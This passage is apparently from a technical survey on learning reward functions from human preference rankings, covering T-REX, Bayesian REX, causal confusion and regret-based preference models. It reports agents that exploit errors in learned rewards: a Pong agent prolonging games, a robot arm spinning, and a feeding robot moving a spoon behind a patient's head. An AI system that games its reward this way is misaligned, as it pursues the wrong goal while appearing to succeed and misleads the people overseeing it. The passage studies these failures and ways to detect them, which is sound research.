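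Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what comparisons could reveal with unlimited data. If a person compares stretches of any length and makes mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Comparing a single step with an empty stretch fixes the zero point, because a step that is usually preferred to an empty stretch must have a positive reward. The frequency of mistakes fixes the scale, since preferring one stretch 73% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less because they show which stretch is better but not by how much.

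If people compare only complete attempts, the reward can also vary by potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and can take any value on steps the agent can't reach. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the stretches have a minimum or maximum length. The table gives part of the answer for T-REX, where comparing stretches of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's reward. In a task that never ends, this constant doesn't affect the best policy, because adding it is a form of shaping. It can change the best policy when attempts can end, because shaping requires the potential to be 0 at the end.

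One remedy is to give every attempt the same fixed length, as in Half Cheetah, so that the agent gains nothing by stopping or stalling. Another is to include some comparisons between stretches of different lengths, though the network may then learn to rank by length alone. The scale of the learned reward is less of a problem, because multiplying the reward by a positive number changes the best policy only if the agent also receives another reward, such as the control penalty for the robots.

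### Why the Pong agent preferred long games

Because of the sigmoid that T-REX applies to its Atari scores, staying in the game always pays something. The undetermined constant still has an effect, because the loss applies to the raw scores, before the sigmoid. Suppose a good observation has a raw score of 1 and a bad one −1:

| Constant added to the raw scores | Reward for the good observation | Reward for the bad observation |
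|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| −4 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

Adding 4 to the reward for each step gives the agent nearly the same reward whatever it does, as long as it keeps playing, while subtracting 4 means a good step earns as much reward as seven bad ones.

A reward that is positive on every step favours long games no matter what the network has learned, because winning ends the game and stops the reward from accumulating. This may explain why the T-REX agent in Pong ended up preferring long games that neither side won or lost by much. Brown and colleagues say that the reward overfitted to the poor demonstrations, the best of which still lost by 6 points. The explanation based on positive rewards is an inference, and neither the T-REX paper nor the D-REX paper tests it by shifting the reward and training again.

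The D-REX paper's comparison with a constant reward supports the same conclusion. D-REX beat a reward of 1 per step in six of seven games. In Pong it lost, with an average score of −9.5 against −5.3, so rewarding the agent only for continuing to play worked at least as well as the learned reward. D-REX's Pong scores had a standard deviation of 9.8, so the learned part of the reward may not have done any harm. It was also sensible in one respect, since the observation with the lowest predicted reward showed the ball returning to play after the opponent had scored. After the sigmoid, however, even that observation gives the agent a small positive reward.

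The D-REX agents that sat at the start screen had the same incentive. Brown and colleagues added idle recordings, which lower the reward for idling but can't make it negative.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A reward network can rank attempts correctly by using a feature that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion, or reward confusion when it affects a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a similar failure in agents that have a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always on the right learned to run right instead of getting the coin. When the mistake is in the reward itself, improving the learning algorithm only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

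Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in conditions that should have favoured the method. Their main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and two in which an assistive robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded up to 324 trajectories from a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random behaviour, as in D-REX, and used the true reward to label every pair without error, up to 52,326 pairs. The network's input included everything the true reward depended on. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories and trained an agent to maximise it.

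| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success of agent with learned reward | Success of agent with true reward | Learned return of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

The last column shows that, in each task, the failing agent scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one. The failing agent had therefore learned to obtain high learned reward, so poor training does not explain its failure.

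In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun at high speed. Fast movement was slightly positively correlated with the true reward in the recordings, and the network gave it a small positive weight. A spinning arm moves far faster than anything in the recordings, so even with that small weight, speed counted for more than the distance to the target.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance as it should have. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

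High accuracy on new pairs did not rule out these failures, because those pairs came from the same kind of recordings, which contained few examples of a spoon behind a head and none of an arm spinning that fast. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in the other two tasks stayed at 10% or below. In Reacher, accuracy on new pairs rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the agent's true return fell from −13 to −43.

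Half Cheetah was easier. With 780 pairs, the learned reward gave a higher score to the agent trained on it than to a better agent trained on the true reward, but with 52,326 pairs it ranked the two correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's most convincing robot results therefore come from a task in which the network has little opportunity to learn the wrong cause.

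### What helps against causal confusion

Removing irrelevant inputs can help if someone knows which ones they are. In Reacher, the agent's performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed more irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing them made no difference in the feeding task, because the misused input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needed.

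An agent does much worse when the reward network lacks a relevant input. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the food information from the reward network, success fell to 4%. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food fell off on the way. An agent with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. T-REX's Seaquest network also lacked a relevant input, the oxygen meter.

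A network can also fail to learn the right concept even when its inputs contain the necessary information. A proper scratch requires contact with the itch, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network received all of these quantities separately and still failed, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input showing whether the robot had just scratched.

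Another remedy is to ask people why they prefer an attempt. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, introduce a method called ReCouPLe that pairs each comparison with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into another list of the same length, φ(τ), which the method splits into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

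$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

The reward is the dot product of φ(τ) and a third vector representing the task description, so it also splits into two parts. The Bradley–Terry loss applies only to the part that matches the reason. One version adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two trajectories' values for the other part.

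Suppose a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one, and gives size as the reason. A network that has learned only colour may score the better trajectory 2 points higher, with the whole lead coming from the part of the reward unrelated to size. The ordinary loss would be 0.13, so training would change the network little. With ReCouPLe, the trajectories tie on the part of the reward that matches the reason, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the lead in the other part adds a penalty of 2² = 4. Training can reduce both the loss and the penalty by shifting the lead from colour to size.

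Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. When they trained on a picking task and a placing task together, a reward learned without reasons correctly ranked 60% of the swapped pairs for picking and 82% for placing. A reward learned with reasons correctly ranked 82% and 94%. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%.

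The confusion was more obvious when the reward was learned from camera images. A network trained only on the picking task ranked just 17% of the swapped pairs correctly, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on the colour. A network trained with reasons on four tasks was at least 96% accurate on each. Agents trained on rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often than agents trained on rewards learned without them.

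These experiments took place in simulation, and a program generated the reasons, so every reason was correct. People may give vague or wrong reasons. Reasons can correct a network that has learned the wrong basis for a rater's preferences, but if raters favour upright robots without realising it, their stated reasons won't mention posture.

### States that the recordings don't cover

An agent that trains on a frozen reward has an incentive to find the reward's errors. Suppose the best familiar behaviour has a true return of 2, which the network predicts correctly. Another 100 unfamiliar behaviours have a true return of 0, and the network's predictions for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the network predicts a return above 2 for at least one of them is about 90%. If it does, an agent that searches thoroughly will choose a worthless behaviour,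 even though most of the predictions are reasonable.

Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two rewards that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on states in the training data (0.21 versus 0.23), but further from it on the states that agents reached during training (0.71 versus 0.60). Label noise had a similar effect. When a simulated rater mislabelled under 3% of pairs, test accuracy did not fall, but the agents did much worse. T-REX's tolerance for wrong rankings on Hopper may therefore not carry over to tasks with more misleading features.

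Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the agent for leaving familiar states, using a classifier to measure how far its behaviour had moved from the training data. Performance got even worse because the agent exploited the classifier's errors as well. A penalty that worked would also limit extrapolation, as in Rank2Reward.

**Refreshing the rankings** during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects errors after the agent has found them. If the arm starts to spin, a person sees clips of it spinning and ranks them below clips of it reaching, and the next version of the reward penalises spinning. The T-REX paper compares its agents with those of Ibarz and colleagues, which received fresh comparisons throughout training. The Ibarz agents scored higher than T-REX in Pong (19 versus −2), Hero (35,000 versus 0), Enduro and Beam Rider. They scored lower in Breakout (85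 versus 221), Seaquest and Q\*bert, though T-REX's Q\*bert score came from a trick.

The scores in Pong and Hero suggest that fresh comparisons help where a frozen reward fails, but the experiments differ in other ways. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. They also used 3,400 comparisons per game, which a program generated from the true score, while T-REX needs at most 66. If each comparison covered a full game, a person could watch 66 in an afternoon but would need several weeks for 3,400. Clips of a second or two would take far less time.

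**Ensembles** reduce errors that differ between networks. If five networks make independent errors in the example above, the standard deviation of their average is 0.45 instead of 1. The chance that any of the 100 worthless behaviours has a predicted return above 2 then drops from 90% to less than 0.1%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share. T-REX's five networks for the robots learned from different pairs but the same few trajectories, so a misleading correlation in those trajectories would affect them all. A more cautious agent could subtract a measure of the networks' disagreement from the average, which would lower the reward in states where the training data doesn't support their predictions well.

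**Bayesian REX** keeps a large collection of rewards that fit the ranking. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, first train a network to summarise each observation as a short list of features, using tasks that require no human labels. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. If Φ(τ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory, the probability of a set of weights *w* given the ranking is

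$$P(w \mid \text{ranking}) \propto P(w) \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{w\cdot\Phi(\tau_j)}}{e^{w\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)} + e^{w\cdot\Phi(\tau_j)}}.$$

*P*(*w*) is the probability of the weights *w* before seeing the ranking, and the product contains the usual Bradley–Terry terms. The network computes the feature totals only once, so testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. A laptop can draw 100,000 sets of weights in 5 minutes.

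Each set gives its own estimate of a policy's return, and the spread of these estimates shows how much uncertainty the ranking leaves. Suppose the rankings show that the weights for size and redness add up to 2, but not what each weight is. Every sampled reward then gives the large red box a value of 2. If the weight for redness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a small red box has an average value of 1, but 5% of the samples put it below 0.1. A designer who checks this lower bound will see that the small red box is a risky choice. Five ordinary networks might not reveal the risk, because they might all have learned to reward colour and given the small red box a high value.

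In Atari games, Bayesian REX produced agents that were competitive with or better than those from methods that learn a single reward. Its lower bounds can be used to rank policies by performance and risk, and to detect agents that exploit the reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, left using these bounds during policy improvement to future work, so at that stage the bounds served to check an agent after training.

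The bounds also depend on the features and on the Bradley–Terry model. If the features don't separate size from colour, no choice of weights will reveal the ambiguity. If raters share a bias, the calculation counts it as reliable evidence, and the bounds will be narrow and wrong.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

Besides errors in the data or the network, the loss may misrepresent how people choose. It assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead prefer the clip with the better decisions.

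They measure this by **regret**, the amount of return that the clip's decisions threw away. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the return that the best policy would collect from state *s* onwards. If the result of each action is certain, the regret of a clip σ that starts in *s*<sub>0</sub> and ends in *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_n)\right),$$

and the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

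$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start 5 steps from the goal and last 2 steps each. In one, the robot moves towards the goal and ends 3 steps away. In the other, it moves away from the goal and ends 7 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. Their regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

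If actions have uncertain results, the formula changes so that luck doesn't count. For each step, it compares the value of the best action with the expected value of the chosen one:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Buying a lottery ticket is then a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Fitting the usual model to preferences based on regret produces a reward that already accounts for each step's future consequences. The two models have the same form, so the best fit scores each step as minus its regret, which is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. An agent trained on those scores still goes to the goal. But comparisons of equally long clips are unaffected by adding a constant to every step's score, and adding 2 changes the scores to 2 and 0. Walking straight to the goal now earns 10, while walking back and forth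 earns 2 for every two steps until the attempt ends. If the attempt can last much longer than 10 steps, the agent never reaches the goal.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one, but that preferences based on summed reward may not, for instance when attempts can differ in length. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result because they allow comparisons between stretches of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths.

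To see which model describes people better, the researchers collected human preferences between clips from a deterministic grid world. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. It also tended to do better in simulations where each model learned from preferences it had generated.

There are several objections to the regret model:

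- **It is expensive to fit.** *V*\* depends on the reward, so every change to the reward requires a new estimate of what the best policy could achieve. Learning from rankings was supposed to avoid that calculation, and Knox and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments.
- **It requires knowledgeable raters.** People have to recognise a good move when they see one. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when the rater has little expertise.
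- **People may reward luck.** Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the way the researchers ask. If so, a designer could tell the raters which to judge.
- **Other models also improve on summed reward.** Yu and colleagues list the regret model next to Preference Transformer, which gives more weight to some moments than to others. Evidence against summed reward is therefore not yet evidence that people judge by regret.

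The choice of model matters less when people rank complete attempts, as in T-REX. If two attempts start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, the regret model and the usual one make identical predictions. The difference is greatest for short clips that stop before the consequences are visible. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

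### Testing a learned reward before use

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the easiest test to run, but a reward can score 97% and still lead an agent to move a spoon behind a patient's head. It is more informative to test the reward on kinds of trajectories missing from the recordings. A designer can script an agent that does nothing, one that fails immediately, one that stalls and one that overshoots the target, then check whether the reward ranks them sensibly against a good attempt. Swapping colours or backgrounds tests whether the reward relies on appearance. These tests don't require training an agent, but they only catch mistakes that someone anticipated.

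It also helps to check which inputs affect the learned reward. Tien and colleagues calculated how a small change in each input would change the reward at each step. In the feeding task, moving the spoon further should lower the reward once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward still increased with this movement, which exposes the error. For Atari, Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen one at a time and measured the change in the reward. In Pong, the reward depended mainly on the ball and the paddles, as it should, but the agent still learned to prolong games. Such checks can reveal a wrong feature, but they don't show how the rewards add up over a whole game.

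On a benchmark with a known true reward, researchers can measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. Yu and colleagues describe three measures for this, called EPIC, DARD and STARC. A small EPIC distance limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than one trained on the true reward. DARD also takes into account how the environment behaves, and STARC gives both an upper and a lower limit on the loss in performance. The choice of states matters as much as the choice of measure, since Tien and colleagues found that the network closer to the true reward on the training data was further from it on the states that agents visited. Researchers can use these measures to help choose a method, but not to test a reward for a task whose true reward is unknown.

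The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a trial agent in a simulator and have a person compare its attempts with the best recorded ones. If the reward scores the agent's attempts higher but the person prefers the recordings, the reward is wrong. If the recordings score higher and the person also prefers them, the agent probably needs more training. The person should repeat the comparison as training continues, because an agent that behaves well at first may later find an error in the reward. A rising learned return doesn't show that the reward is right, since it also rises when the agent exploits an error.
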